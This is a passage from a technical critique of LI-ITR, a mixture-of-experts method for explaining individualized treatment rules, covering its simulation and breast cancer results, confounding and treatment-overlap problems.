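In training, each image's weight for an expert is the probability that the image reaches that expert. If the first gate passes an image on with probability 0.8 and the second accepts it with probability 0.5, its weight for the second expert is 0.4. Each gate has to accept a minimum share of the images, since otherwise it could accept only the few easiest ones. The procedure stops when the experts cover at least 90% of cases or when the accuracy of the residual, the network that handles the remaining cases, falls below 70%.

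The table gives the results on three medical tasks. Each score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Task | Original classifier | Experts (share of cases covered) | Experts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, HAM10000 | 0.96 | 0.95 (90%) | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, SIIM-ISIC | 0.85 | 0.84 (94%) | 0.82 |
| Fluid around the lungs on X-ray | 0.91 | 0.87 (98%) | 0.86 |

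The experts score close to the original model, but the comparison favors them because their score leaves out the hardest cases, while the original's covers all of them. To identify malignant skin lesions, one expert relied on signs of regression together with a blue-white veil, and another on irregular streaks, dots and globules. A single readable model gave the same signs for every malignant lesion.

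The residual is useful because it identifies the cases that no simple explanation worked for. Ghosh and colleagues found that the original classifier also did badly on the images left at the end. A doctor who learns that a patient is in this group has a reason to distrust the prediction. LI-ITR has no such group, so every patient gets an expert whether or not a simple rule fits her.

### LI-ITR step by step

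LI-ITR explains an existing outcome model, and its experts are local treatment rules.

1. Train a flexible outcome model on real patient records.
2. Encode the patient as a few latent variables, add noise to them and decode the results into synthetic patients.
3. Give each synthetic patient one of the two treatments at random, with probability 0.5.
4. Run the outcome model on every synthetic patient and store its prediction.
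5. Fit K linear experts with treatment interactions, together with a gating network.
6. Run the real patient through the gate, take the expert it selects and read off the rule.

Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues use several experts because treatment effects may be opposite even within the neighbourhood around one patient, as in the enzyme example. The gate can also send badly generated synthetic patients to another expert so that they don't distort the patient's own rule.

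### Synthetic patients from a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder takes a patient's characteristics x and returns a normal distribution over a few latent variables z, which are numbers that summarize the patient. The decoder takes z and returns a distribution over characteristics. If kidney function drives both creatinine and the estimated filtration rate, one latent variable may represent kidney function. Changing that variable changes both measurements together, whereas LIME's default sampler changes each one separately. Most latent variables don't have such a clear meaning, and the method doesn't require one.

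Training maximizes

E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − β · KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

- q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for this patient, and E_q is an average over it.
- p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution, so the first term is high when the decoder can recover the patient from z.
- p(z) is the prior, a set of independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.
- KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior.

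For one latent variable with encoder mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). It is zero when m = 0 and s = 1, and 0.82 when m = 1 and s = 0.5. The weight β sets how heavily training penalises this divergence. A larger β brings the latent variables closer to independence, which makes it safer to change them separately, but they then carry less information about the individual. If β is far too large, the encoder returns almost the same distribution for everyone and the decoder can produce only typical patients, so the "neighbours" of an unusual patient would not resemble her.

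The noise step is

z′ = z + α · ε,

where each component of ε is an independent standard normal draw and α lies between 0 and 1. The decoder turns each z′ into a synthetic patient. LI-ITR doesn't weight these patients by distance, so α does the job that the kernel width does in LIME. But the same α can change creatinine by 0.05 mg/dL for one patient and by 0.5 for another, because the decoder is nonlinear. A doctor would learn more from the range of creatinine values among the synthetic patients than from α itself.

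The autoencoder lowers the risk of generating impossible patients but doesn't eliminate it. In the breast cancer data, Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues left out one woman with extreme values because her synthetic neighbours fell outside the range of the training data. For strongly correlated features, they suggest a different type of autoencoder that puts extra weight on making the latent variables independent. They also present local fitting without the original training data as an advantage, since hospitals often can't share records. But only the last steps can be done without that data, because somebody with access to patient records has to train the autoencoder first.

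Realistic sampling can hide which of two correlated features a model uses. Suppose the contrast is −5c, where c is standardized creatinine, and every synthetic patient has a standardized filtration rate of exactly r = −c. The formulas −5c, 5r and −2.5c + 2.5r then fit equally well, however many synthetic patients are sampled. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues deal with correlated features by penalizing the squared coefficients. Here the penalty would favour the third formula, because its squared coefficients add up to 12.5 instead of 25. A doctor would read that filtration rate accounts for half of the advice, although the model doesn't use it. LIME varies creatinine and filtration rate independently, which produces impossible patients but would reveal which of the two the model uses.

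### Treatment by coin toss

The autoencoder generates only patient characteristics, and a fair coin assigns each synthetic patient's treatment. If the autoencoder also generated the treatment, it would reproduce doctors' prescribing patterns. When doctors almost always prescribe an aromatase inhibitor to women like a given patient, almost every synthetic patient similar to her would take one too, and the experts would have little information about tamoxifen. The coin makes treatment independent of the characteristics and gives it the largest possible variance, 0.25, compared with 0.0475 if only one synthetic patient in twenty took tamoxifen. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues justify this step by assuming overlap, which means that every patient has some chance of receiving either treatment. A later section considers patients who would never receive one of them.

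The coin isn't strictly necessary, because an analyst could fit the experts directly to the model's contrast.

### Fitting the experts

For a synthetic patient with characteristics X′ and treatment T′, expert k predicts

μₖ = βₖ₁ᵀH₀ + (βₖ₂ᵀH₁) · T′.

H₀ contains the prognostic variables and H₁ the tailoring variables. Both can include a constant, and the same variable can appear in both. The likelihood for the model's prediction Ŷ is

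p(Ŷ | X′, T′) = Σₖ πₖ(X′) · D(Ŷ | μₖ, σₖ),

where D is a distribution such as the normal. The weights πₖ again come from a softmax, but the scores come from a neural network with several layers.

The gate receives the characteristics but not the treatment, so βₖ₂ᵀH₁ is the whole contrast. If the gate also received the treatment, it could send the same patient to expert 1 with tamoxifen and to expert 2 with an aromatase inhibitor. The contrast would then be the difference between two experts' predictions, which neither expert's interaction coefficients would describe. For the breast cancer data, Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues used separate components for the prognostic and treatment parts so that they could keep the treatment part simple and shrink its coefficients by a different amount.

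The likelihood can also be sensitive to errors in the treatment effect that barely change R². In the previous section's central example, f(x, t) = 10x + t · τ(x), where τ is +1 within 0.1 of zero and −1 elsewhere. A single linear surrogate had an R² of 0.995 but gave the wrong advice for the patient at zero. Two experts, 10x + t and 10x − t, reproduce the model exactly if the gate assigns cases within 0.1 of zero to the first and all others to the second. Cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 100, from 0.18 to 0.0018, raises R² by only about 0.005, but with normal errors and a fitted spread it adds ½ · ln 100, or about 2.3, to the average log-likelihood per case. Adding the second expert therefore improves the objective substantially, although training can still stop at a worse solution.

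### Why each patient needs exactly one expert

In an ordinary mixture, the prediction is a weighted average of the experts' predictions. In the enzyme example with a softer gate (s₁ − s₂ = −2x), expert 2 has a weight of 0.77 for a patient at x = 0.6. It predicts a contrast of −0.2, so a doctor who reads only this expert would not treat. Expert 1 has a weight of 0.23 and predicts 2.2. The weighted average is +0.36, so the mixture recommends treatment.

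Averaging the experts' coefficients doesn't give the mixture's slope, because the weights also change with x. At x = 0.6, the weighted average of the two slopes is −1.07, but the mixture's slope is −1.93. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues add that soft assignment can bias the coefficients when the gate learns a shortcut that dominates the choice of expert.

LI-ITR moves toward a single expert in two stages. The first adds a penalty to the log-likelihood, so that training maximizes

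Σⱼ log p(Ŷⱼ | X′ⱼ, T′ⱼ) + λ Σⱼ Σₖ πⱼₖ log πⱼₖ,

where j runs over the synthetic patients. The inner sum of the second term is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. With two experts it is −0.69 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, −0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one expert has all the weight. A larger λ therefore pushes the weights toward 0 and 1, but they may never get there.

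The second stage gives the expert with the largest weight a weight of exactly 1 and the others 0. This creates a difficulty for training, which works by following derivatives. A tiny change in the gate's scores usually leaves the choice of expert unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement. The straight-through estimator avoids this by writing the weights as

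π̃ = StopGradient(e − π) + π,

where e is the list with a single 1. If π is (0.7, 0.3), then e − π is (0.3, −0.3), and adding π gives (1, 0). The prediction therefore uses one expert. When the program calculates derivatives, it treats the part inside StopGradient as a constant, so the derivatives are those of the soft weights. They are not the true derivatives of the function that produces the prediction, but they tell the optimizer which way to move the scores.

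Hard assignment can leave experts unused. An expert with a weight of 0 on every case has no influence on the likelihood, so its coefficients don't improve, and the gate becomes less and less likely to select it. The entropy penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is also zero when every case is assigned to the same expert. Ismail and colleagues added their penalty on unused experts for this reason, and their linear mixture with a neural gate had a 6% larger error without it. The objective that Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues give has no such term. If only one expert is used, LI-ITR reduces to a single linear surrogate with treatment interactions and more realistic samples.

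Jordan and Jacobs chose soft assignment for a different reason. Splitting data into separate regions leaves fewer cases to fit each expert, which makes the estimates more variable. Soft boundaries let neighbouring regions share cases. Having few cases per expert matters less for LI-ITR, because an analyst can generate as many synthetic patients as the computer can handle. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues used 100,000 and 800,000 in their simulations.

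### Reading the rule

The program finds the patient's expert by running her real characteristics through the trained gate. That expert's rule is to treat if βₖ₂ᵀH₁ is positive. In the enzyme example, a patient at x = 0.3 gets expert 2, whose contrast is 1 − 2x. For her this is 0.4, so the advice is to treat, and it would switch if her activity rose above 0.5. A patient at x = −0.3 also has a contrast of 0.4 and the same advice, but her expert's contrast is 1 + 2x, so her advice would switch if her activity fell below −0.5.

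These explanations are fragile near the gate's boundary. Patients at −0.01 and 0.01 both have a contrast of 0.98, but one rule has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of −2, so a trivial difference in a blood test would reverse the apparent effect of the enzyme. The advice stays the same here because the two lines meet at zero. LI-ITR doesn't require the experts' contrasts to match where their regions meet, so in other cases the advice could change abruptly too.

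### What the gate hides

A doctor can read the selected expert but not the reason for its selection, because the gate is a neural network. This can remove the most important part of the explanation. In the central example, the patient at x = 0 gets the expert 10x + t, whose treatment part is +1 with no tailoring variable, as if the treatment worked equally well for everyone like her. Yet x alone determines who benefits, and a patient at x = 0.2 should not get the treatment. Only the gate contains that information, so the expert is faithful to the model and easy to read but doesn't show the doctor why this patient differs from the others.

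The sales data of Ismail and colleagues suggest how much a gate can contribute to prediction accuracy. The errors are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| One linear model | 1,499 |
| 20 linear experts, linear gate | 1,299 |
| 20 linear experts, neural gate | 671 |
| Neural network | 458 |

Replacing the readable gate with a neural one accounted for about three quarters of the improvement from one linear model to the best linear mixture. But on several time-series datasets, the readable gate was about as accurate as the neural one. In an artificial dataset whose three groups each depended on a different feature, the experts under the readable gate gave most weight to the right features, while one expert under the neural gate gave its largest weight to the wrong one. An opaque gate is sometimes necessary for accuracy, but an analyst should check whether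 it is.

A linear gate with two experts can divide a single variable at only one point, so the central example needs three experts, for values below −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, and above 0.1. The outer two use the same rule. This takes more formulas, but a doctor can see where the advice changes. With many variables, the formulas become unmanageable. For the sales data, which have 30 features, a linear gate with 20 experts needs at least 600 coefficients, and the experts need at least 600 more.

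Ismail and colleagues print one complete mixture small enough to read. It predicts electricity use from three earlier values. Its two experts have nearly the same coefficients (1.17 and 1.13 for the most important value), so a reader can't tell from them why the model needs both. Chatterjee and colleagues propose using decision trees as gates, which could follow more complicated boundaries and still be readable, but they leave this for future work.

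| Method | Purpose | Experts | Gate | Experts used per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and Jacobs | Predict | Linear | Linear | Weighted average |
| Ismail and colleagues | Predict | Linear models or soft trees | Linear or neural | One |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Predict | Tree, support vector machine, quadratic discriminant | Linear | Weighted average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Explain a model | Logical rules | Neural, in sequence | One, or the residual |
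| LI-ITR | Explain a model | Linear with treatment interactions | Neural | One |

An analyst who keeps the neural gate can explain it with another surrogate, such as a shallow tree that predicts which expert each synthetic patient gets. In the central example, this tree would recover the boundaries at −0.1 and 0.1. The tree would need its own fidelity check. A simpler precaution is to also compute the advice of the expert with the second-largest weight. If both experts favour the same drug, the recommendation doesn't depend on which of them the gate chose. If they disagree and their weights are close, the doctor should know that before relying on the rule.

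## How well did the mixture method do in simulation and in breast cancer data?

Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues tested LI-ITR on simulated patients and on the breast cancer records. The right treatment for each patient is known only in the simulation, where LI-ITR did very well. The breast cancer results look good too, but they depend on a few unusual women and on an outcome that leaves out most of what matters in choosing the drug.

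### A simulation with four regions

Each simulated patient starts from one hidden number Z, spread evenly between 0 and 20. Four characteristics follow from it, with some noise. X₁ and X₃ rise and fall with the sine of Z, and X₂ and X₄ with its cosine. The outcome is

Y = 2.25X₁ + 1.65X₂ + 1.55X₃ + 1.25X₄ + T · (aₖ + bₖX₁ + cₖX₂) + noise.

The prognostic part is the same for everyone. Splitting X₁ and X₂ at their medians gives four regions, and each region k has its own a, b and c. X₃ and X₄ also influence who gets treated, so they are confounders, but the outcome model includes both.

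Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues trained the black-box model on 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 patients, generated 100,000 or 800,000 synthetic ones, and tested the rules on 1,000 new patients. The table shows the average error in each patient's treatment coefficients for the runs with 100,000 synthetic patients.

| Coefficient | LI-ITR, 2,000 trained on | LI-ITR, 40,000 | LIME, 2,000 | LIME, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
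| Constant (a) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| X₁ (b) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.47 | 1.48 |
| X₂ (c) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Twenty times as much training data barely changed LIME's errors, and eight times as many synthetic patients didn't reduce them, so the errors don't come from noise. They probably occur because LIME fits one line to synthetic patients from several regions and blends their treatment effects. LIME's average errors on the prognostic coefficients, where there is nothing to blend, were all below 0.03, so an analyst who checked only those would have missed the problem.

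LI-ITR's average errors were small, but a few patients may have had large ones. With 2,000 training patients and 800,000 synthetic ones, the average error for X₂ was 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.43. All the published errors are positive, which suggests they are averages of absolute values. If so, most patients had almost no error and a few had a large one. For instance, an error of 2.2 for 4% of patients and none for the rest would give about the same average and standard deviation. This could happen if the gate sent some patients near a boundary to the expert for the neighbouring region.

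### Choosing the right treatment

The next table gives the percentage of test patients for whom each method chose the better treatment. For the last two columns, Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues added a quadratic term to the true treatment effect but left the experts linear, so they had the wrong form. The LI-ITR and LIME figures are for 100,000 synthetic patients.

| Method | Linear effect, 2,000 | Linear effect, 40,000 | Quadratic term, 2,000 | Quadratic term, 40,000 |
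|---|---|---|---|---|
| LI-ITR | 99.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Black-box model | 98.9 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Causal forest | 97.1 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| LIME | 87.8 | 88.1 | 95.0 | 94.8 |
| Q-learning | 83.6 | 83.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Outcome-weighted learning | 82.8 | 83.2 | 82.0 | 94.3 |

With 2,000 training patients, LI-ITR was right slightly more often than the black-box model it was explaining. It could only do better by disagreeing with that model, so the improvement also means its fidelity was slightly imperfect. The simulated truth is linear within each region, which is the form LI-ITR fits, so its experts could smooth out some of the black-box model's errors.

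The simulation suits LI-ITR in other ways too. One hidden number generates all four characteristics, which makes them easy for an autoencoder to compress. The published coefficients also suggest that the experts included treatment interactions only with X₁ and X₂, the two true tailoring variables. An analyst with hospital records wouldn't know which variables those were. The simulation is still a useful check that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, and it isn't trivial to pass, since LIME fails it.

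We can learn little from two of the comparisons. Outcome-weighted learning searched for a single linear rule, which can't represent four regions. Q-learning's accuracy barely changed as the data grew, so it probably had the same limitation. Causal forest, a stronger competitor, did clearly worse than LI-ITR with 2,000 patients but nearly as well with 40,000.

With the quadratic term, LI-ITR's advantage disappeared. It was 0.2 percentage points ahead of causal forest with 2,000 training patients and 0.2 behind with 10,000, differences small enough that they could be due to chance in a test set of 1,000. With 40,000 training patients, LI-ITR's recommendations were wrong for 16 test patients, causal forest's for 6 and the black-box model's for 7. More data improved the other two but not LI-ITR, because its remaining mistakes come from approximating a curve with straight lines.

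Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues call LI-ITR highly robust to this kind of misspecification. Its accuracy is high, but the quadratic term seems to have made the problem easier. LIME rose from 88% to 95% and Q-learning from 84% to 94%, perhaps because the term moved many patients' treatment contrasts further from zero. A harder test would put the curvature where the contrast is near zero, since a small error there changes the recommended treatment. It would also help to know how often a rule that gives everyone the same treatment would be right. If that were around 83% in the original problem, Q-learning and outcome-weighted learning would have learned nothing useful.

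### The breast cancer results

The outcome in the breast cancer data is the change in a liver enzyme, aspartate aminotransferase (AST). Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues calculated it by subtracting each woman's AST level in the eight weeks before she started her drug from her level 4 to 12 weeks after. A rise in AST is bad, so a positive contrast here counts against tamoxifen.

They trained a neural network on 1,364 women and kept 455 for testing. Its inputs were the drug, nine blood tests from before treatment (including AST) and the women's other characteristics. The network had an R² of 0.91 on the test data, compared with 0.78 for a linear model. They then built local rules for 454 of the test women. The value in the table is the estimated average change in AST, in units per litre (U/L), if every woman took the drug the method recommends, so lower is better.

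| Method | Women recommended an aromatase inhibitor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| LI-ITR | 28 | −2.922 |
| Black-box model | 30 | −2.800 |
| Causal forest | 0 | −2.733 |
| LIME | 30 | −2.413 |
| Outcome-weighted learning | 41 | −2.403 |
| Q-learning | 85 | −2.196 |

LI-ITR's predictions differed from the network's by 0.17 on average, and LIME's by 0.54. This measures fidelity on the outcome, and a method can predict outcomes closely but still get the difference between treatments wrong. The main text should also report decision fidelity, meaning how often each method recommends the same treatment as the network, because the counts in the table don't show this. LIME and the network each recommended an aromatase inhibitor to 30 women, but the values of their rules differ, so they can't have been the same 30 women. LI-ITR recommended one to 28 women, so it could have disagreed with the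 network on anywhere from 2 to 58 women.

The calculations in the next two parts are not in the paper. They use its published averages, standard deviations and ranges.

### How hard is this outcome to predict?

The R² of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds because the outcome is the change in AST between a first blood test and one taken up to twelve weeks later, and the first value is an input to the model. A woman who starts with a very high AST will usually show a large fall, whichever drug she takes.

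Consider a rule that ignores everything about a woman and predicts that she will end up at the cohort's average, 23.6 U/L. Her predicted change is then 23.6 minus her starting value. The rule's errors have the same standard deviation as the later values, 14.4, while the changes have a standard deviation of 22.6. Across the full cohort, this gives

R² = 1 − 14.4² / 22.6² = 1 − 207 / 511 ≈ 0.59.

Much of this comes from one woman, whose AST fell by 731. The highest starting value in the cohort was 750 and the lowest later value was 5, so she must have started at 736 or above and ended at 19 or below. The average change among the 1,819 women was −1.0, so she contributes 730² / 1,819, or about 293, which is 57% of the total variance of 511.

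The test R² therefore depends heavily on whether she was in the test set. If the other test women resembled the rest of the cohort, predicting a later AST of 23.6 U/L for everyone would give an R² of about 0.85 with her and about 0.05 without her. If she was included, the network is only a little better than this rule, which ignores all patient characteristics when predicting the later AST, and the linear model is worse. If she wasn't, the network's typical error would be between 4 and 5 U/L, which would be surprisingly accurate given 1,364 training patients and an outcome with such extreme values. Either way, the gap between the network's 0.91 and the linear model's 0.78 is weak evidence that this problem needs a neural network.

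A simple fix would be to use the later AST as the outcome and keep the starting AST as an input. The true treatment contrasts and the best treatments would stay the same, because a woman's starting AST cancels out of the contrast, but the subtraction would no longer inflate R².

### Do the values differ by more than luck?

LI-ITR's value is 0.122 better than the black-box model's. Over 454 women, this is a difference of about 55 U/L in a weighted sum, and a single woman could account for it. The formula for value counts only women who took the recommended drug, and it gives each woman who took tamoxifen a weight of about four, because about a quarter of the cohort took it. If one of these women had a rise of 14 U/L, an ordinary change in this cohort, she would add 56 U/L to the sum of any rule that recommends tamoxifen to her, but nothing to the sum of a rule that recommends an aromatase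 inhibitor.

Some women may have weights much larger than 4. In the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, *No evidence for genotype-treatment interactions with breast cancer endocrine therapy adverse effects* found that 271 of 1,195 women on tamoxifen were premenopausal, compared with 59 of 1,544 on aromatase inhibitors. If prescribing followed the same pattern in the breast cancer data, older women rarely took tamoxifen, and the ones who took it have large weights. A rise of only 5.5 U/L in a woman with a weight of 10 would produce the same gap.

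The more important comparison is with giving everyone the same drug. Causal forest recommended tamoxifen to all 454 women, so its value is the value of giving everyone tamoxifen. LI-ITR improves on that value by 0.19 U/L, less than 1% of the median AST of 20. The standard error of this difference is roughly 0.4, assuming that every woman had the same chance of receiving tamoxifen and that the changes had a standard deviation of 15, as they do when the extreme patient is excluded. The main text gives no confidence intervals for the values.

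The data are consistent with individualizing treatment having no benefit for this outcome, but they don't rule out a benefit, because only about 110 of the women in the test set had taken tamoxifen. These results come from the method's developers and from a single split of the data. Repeating the analysis over many random splits would show how much the ranking of methods changes, and an independent team could do this with another hospital's records.

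### Is tamoxifen easier on the liver?

LI-ITR recommends tamoxifen for 94% of women, whereas their doctors had prescribed it to 24.5%. A rule that departs this far from what doctors prescribed needs outside evidence. One source is a randomized trial of liver damage that Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues cite, *A prospective, randomized study on hepatotoxicity of anastrozole compared with tamoxifen*. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2014) assigned 353 postmenopausal Chinese women to tamoxifen or to anastrozole, an aromatase inhibitor, and followed them for three years.

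| Over three years | Tamoxifen | Anastrozole |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal liver blood tests | 24.6% | 24.7% |
| Fatty liver on a scan | 41.1% | 14.6% |

The blood tests included AST, and a result counted as abnormal if it was more than 1.5 times the upper limit of normal. The two groups were also similar at three months, close to the end of the window in the LI-ITR analysis. These results give no reason to think that tamoxifen protects the liver, though they don't exclude a difference of one or two units in average AST, since a change that small rarely takes anyone over the threshold.

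The scans clearly indicate the opposite. Lin and colleagues counted women who dropped out as cases of fatty liver, which inflates both figures, but the gap remains when those women are excluded (32.6% against 9.6%). AstraZeneca, which makes anastrozole, paid for the trial, and doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. However, independent radiologists reviewed the scans. LiverTox's *Tamoxifen* (2020), from a US National Institutes of Health reference on drug-induced liver injury, also describes the risk of fatty liver as far lower on aromatase inhibitors. It lists switching to one as an option for women whose liver enzymes stay high on tamoxifen.

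The two kinds of evidence can both be right because they cover different periods. According to LiverTox, fatty liver usually becomes visible one to two years after a woman starts tamoxifen. The LI-ITR analysis covers only the first twelve weeks of a treatment that lasts about five years. A rule that selects the drug with the lower AST at twelve weeks can therefore select the one that does more harm to the liver later.

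The rule also optimizes only AST and ignores cancer outcomes. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues present it as a way to control side effects when the drugs offer similar survival, and say that efficacy should guide the choice too. Aydiner and Tas (2008), in *Meta-analysis of trials comparing anastrozole and tamoxifen for adjuvant treatment*, combined four randomized trials in postmenopausal women and found a hazard ratio of 0.77 in favour of anastrozole (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.85) for recurrence and the other events counted in event-free survival. For most postmenopausal women, a difference in AST of a fraction of a unit is a poor reason to accept a higher risk of recurrence.

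### Two women with different explanations

Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues compare two women from the test set, Subjects 10 and 100, to show what the explanations look like. Both local models fit the network closely, with R² values of 0.96 and 0.97.

| | Subject 10 | Subject 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of tamoxifen | Large, raises AST | Much smaller |
| Strongest interactions | Bilirubin (negative), creatinine (positive) | Race and marital status are prominent |
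| Creatinine's interaction | Positive | Negative |
| Clinical picture | Blood tests in the normal range | Higher body mass index, raised liver enzymes |

Subject 10's treatment contrast is the main effect plus each interaction coefficient multiplied by her own value for that variable, so the large positive main effect alone doesn't show that tamoxifen is bad for her. The main effect equals the contrast only for a patient whose interacting variables are all zero on whatever scale the program uses. The paper mainly compares the two women's coefficients, and its text doesn't report either woman's total contrast or recommended drug, which a doctor would look for first.

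Creatinine's change of sign may mean that the network learned a curved relationship, so that more creatinine makes tamoxifen look worse for one woman and better for the other. Or the coefficients may be unstable, because creatinine, blood urea nitrogen and the estimated filtration rate all measure kidney function, and a linear fit can split an effect among such variables in many ways.

The filtration rate is a particular concern because its median is 60 and half of the women have values between 60 and 61, which can't be the real spread of kidney function in 1,819 people. Many laboratories report any healthy result as "above 60", and the dataset probably stored those results as 60. Near such a patient, the recorded value gives almost no information about her kidneys, but the network still takes it as an input and the autoencoder can still generate values of 58 or 63. Retraining the network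 on resampled patients and refitting both local models would show whether creatinine's signs stay the same. The 0.96 and 0.97 can't show this because they measure only closeness to a single network.

Race and marital status are harder to defend as reasons. A woman's marital status doesn't affect how her liver handles tamoxifen. It may be a proxy for age, alcohol use or how soon she came back for her blood test, or the network may have fitted noise in a small group. Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues say the differences between the two women are to be expected given Subject 100's body mass index, liver enzymes and marital status, and that these differences show which predictors the network relies on for patients like her. If so, the explanation is useful because it exposes a reason that a doctor should question, but it shouldn't be read as a finding about married women and tamoxifen.

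The woman whom Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues excluded because her synthetic neighbours fell outside the range of the training data may be as informative as these two. She could be the woman whose AST fell by 731, which would put that woman in the test set and explain the high R², but extreme values of another blood test could also have pushed her neighbours out of range. Excluding her was right, since the network's predictions for those neighbours would have been guesses. A hospital would need an automatic check that withholds the rule when more than a stated number of synthetic neighbours fall outside the training range. Without it, a similar patient would get a recommendation and coefficients that looked no different from other patients'.

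## Does a faithful explanation show that the advice is right?

The local models for Subjects 10 and 100 copied the neural network closely, but whether the network was right about tamoxifen is a separate question. Let Δg and Δf again be the surrogate's and the black-box model's treatment contrasts, and write τ for the difference the treatment would really make to patients like this one. The error in the explanation, taken as a statement about the patient, is

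Δg − τ = (Δg − Δf) + (Δf − τ).

Analysts can measure Δg − Δf, the gap between the treatment effects predicted by the explanation and the model, as precisely as they like by running both on the same cases. They can't observe Δf − τ, the gap between the model's prediction and the patient's true treatment effect, because each patient takes only one treatment. Making the explanation perfectly faithful to the model reduces Δg − Δf to zero but doesn't change Δf − τ.

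### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has treated 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease. Without a certain drug, 40% of severe patients and 80% of mild patients recover. The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, and doctors gave it mostly to the severe patients.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 80 | 20 | 100 |
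| Recovered | 40 (50%) | 18 (90%) | 58 (58%) |
| Not given the drug | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Recovered | 8 (40%) | 64 (80%) | 72 (72%) |

If the records don't include severity, a model trained on them predicts a 58% chance of recovery with the drug and 72% without it, a treatment contrast of −14 points. A perfectly faithful surrogate gives that contrast as the reason to withhold the drug, even though the drug would help every one of these patients.

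The usual checks don't reveal the problem. New patients at the same hospital would also recover 58% and 72% of the time, so the model's predictions would look accurate on held-out data. With a thousand times as many records, the estimate would still be −14 percentage points, only more precise.

### Which recorded variables are confounders?

If the records include severity, a good model estimates a contrast of +10 in both groups. A SHAP explanation of that contrast gives severity a contribution of zero because the drug helps both groups equally, but leaving severity out of the model would reverse the advice.

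*ConfoundingSHAP* measures how much each recorded variable matters in this sense. For any set S of variables, it defines the remaining bias as

b(S) = δ(S) − τ(S).

Here δ(S) is the difference in recorded outcomes between treated and untreated patients who have the same values for the variables in S, and τ(S) is the average treatment effect among those patients after adjusting for every recorded variable. In the example, the bias is −14 − 10 = −24 points when S is empty and zero when S includes severity. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the bias among the variables. Severity is the only variable, so it is assigned all −24 points.

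The bias also has a formula that shows what makes a variable a confounder. With S empty, it is

b = Cov(π, μ₁) / e + Cov(π, μ₀) / (1 − e),

where π is a patient's probability of getting the drug, μ₁ and μ₀ are the expected outcomes with and without it, and e is the share of all patients who got it. In the example both covariances are −0.06 and e is 0.5, which gives −0.12 − 0.12 = −0.24. If doctors prescribed the drug more often on Mondays, the weekday would predict treatment but have no covariance with recovery, so it would cause no bias. A prognostic variable that doctors ignore when prescribing causes none either, provided it isn't correlated with something they do consider.

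The method passed a useful test on data from a randomized HIV trial. Its scores were close to zero on the original data, and when the researchers altered the data to create confounding, it gave the largest scores to the right variables. They also applied it to 5,735 intensive care patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart. It identified a severity score as one of the confounders and gave a score close to zero to the patient's ID number, which the researchers had added as a check. That analysis took over an hour and a half for ten variables.

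The method can't detect a confounder that nobody recorded, because it treats adjustment for all the recorded variables as correct. If severity is missing from the hospital's records, the method treats −14 as the true effect and finds no bias. Biases can also cancel out. *ConfoundingSHAP* constructs a case with two confounders in which the estimated effect is right without adjusting for either, but wrong after adjusting for only one. So it isn't safe to drop a variable just because its score is zero.

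A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, severe cases are 60 percentage points more common among treated patients, and severity lowers recovery by 40 points, so the bias is 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. A weaker confounder is enough to produce a small contrast. A hidden factor that is 15 percentage points more common in one treatment group and lowers recovery by 20 points would produce a 3-point contrast even if the treatments were equally effective. A doctor may be able to judge whether such a factor is likely, but a surrogate's coefficients don't help with that judgment.

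### Patients who never received one of the treatments

Even when the records include every confounder, a model can learn a treatment's effect only from patients who received it. Suppose patients score 50 on some health measure without a drug, whatever their creatinine, and 57 − 3 × creatinine with it. The drug's benefit falls to 1 point at a creatinine of 2 mg/dL, and doctors never prescribe it above that level. For a patient at 3, a linear model extends the line and predicts 48 with the drug, 2 points lower than without it. A random forest can't extend a trend, so it predicts about 51, as it does for patients near 2, which is about 1 point higher than without the drug. The two models give opposite advice, and the records include no treated patients above 2 who could show which is right. A local surrogate could fit either model perfectly.

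Local methods run into this problem easily because they can query a model about any combination of patient and treatment. LI-ITR randomly assigns each treatment to half of the synthetic patients, so half of the predictions for this patient's neighbourhood would be guesses. The woman whom Khadem Charvadeh and colleagues excluded had extreme characteristics, but a patient with ordinary characteristics can also belong to a group that never gets one of the drugs.

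*Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) describes the most common remedy, which is to estimate each patient's probability of treatment and exclude patients for whom it is extreme. For a single recommendation, this becomes a check to run before producing any explanation:

1. Using real records, estimate the patient's probability of receiving each treatment.
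2. Withhold the recommendation if either probability is below a threshold fixed in advance.
3. Run the same check on the synthetic neighbours and drop those that fail.
4. Show the doctor how many of the most similar real patients took each drug.

The last step matters because the estimated probabilities also come from a model, and "2 of the 50 most similar women took tamoxifen" is easier to judge than a probability of 0.04. The threshold is a compromise. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) builds one of its study groups from people with more than a 1% chance of receiving each treatment, but at 1%, only about one in a hundred similar patients would have taken the rarer drug.

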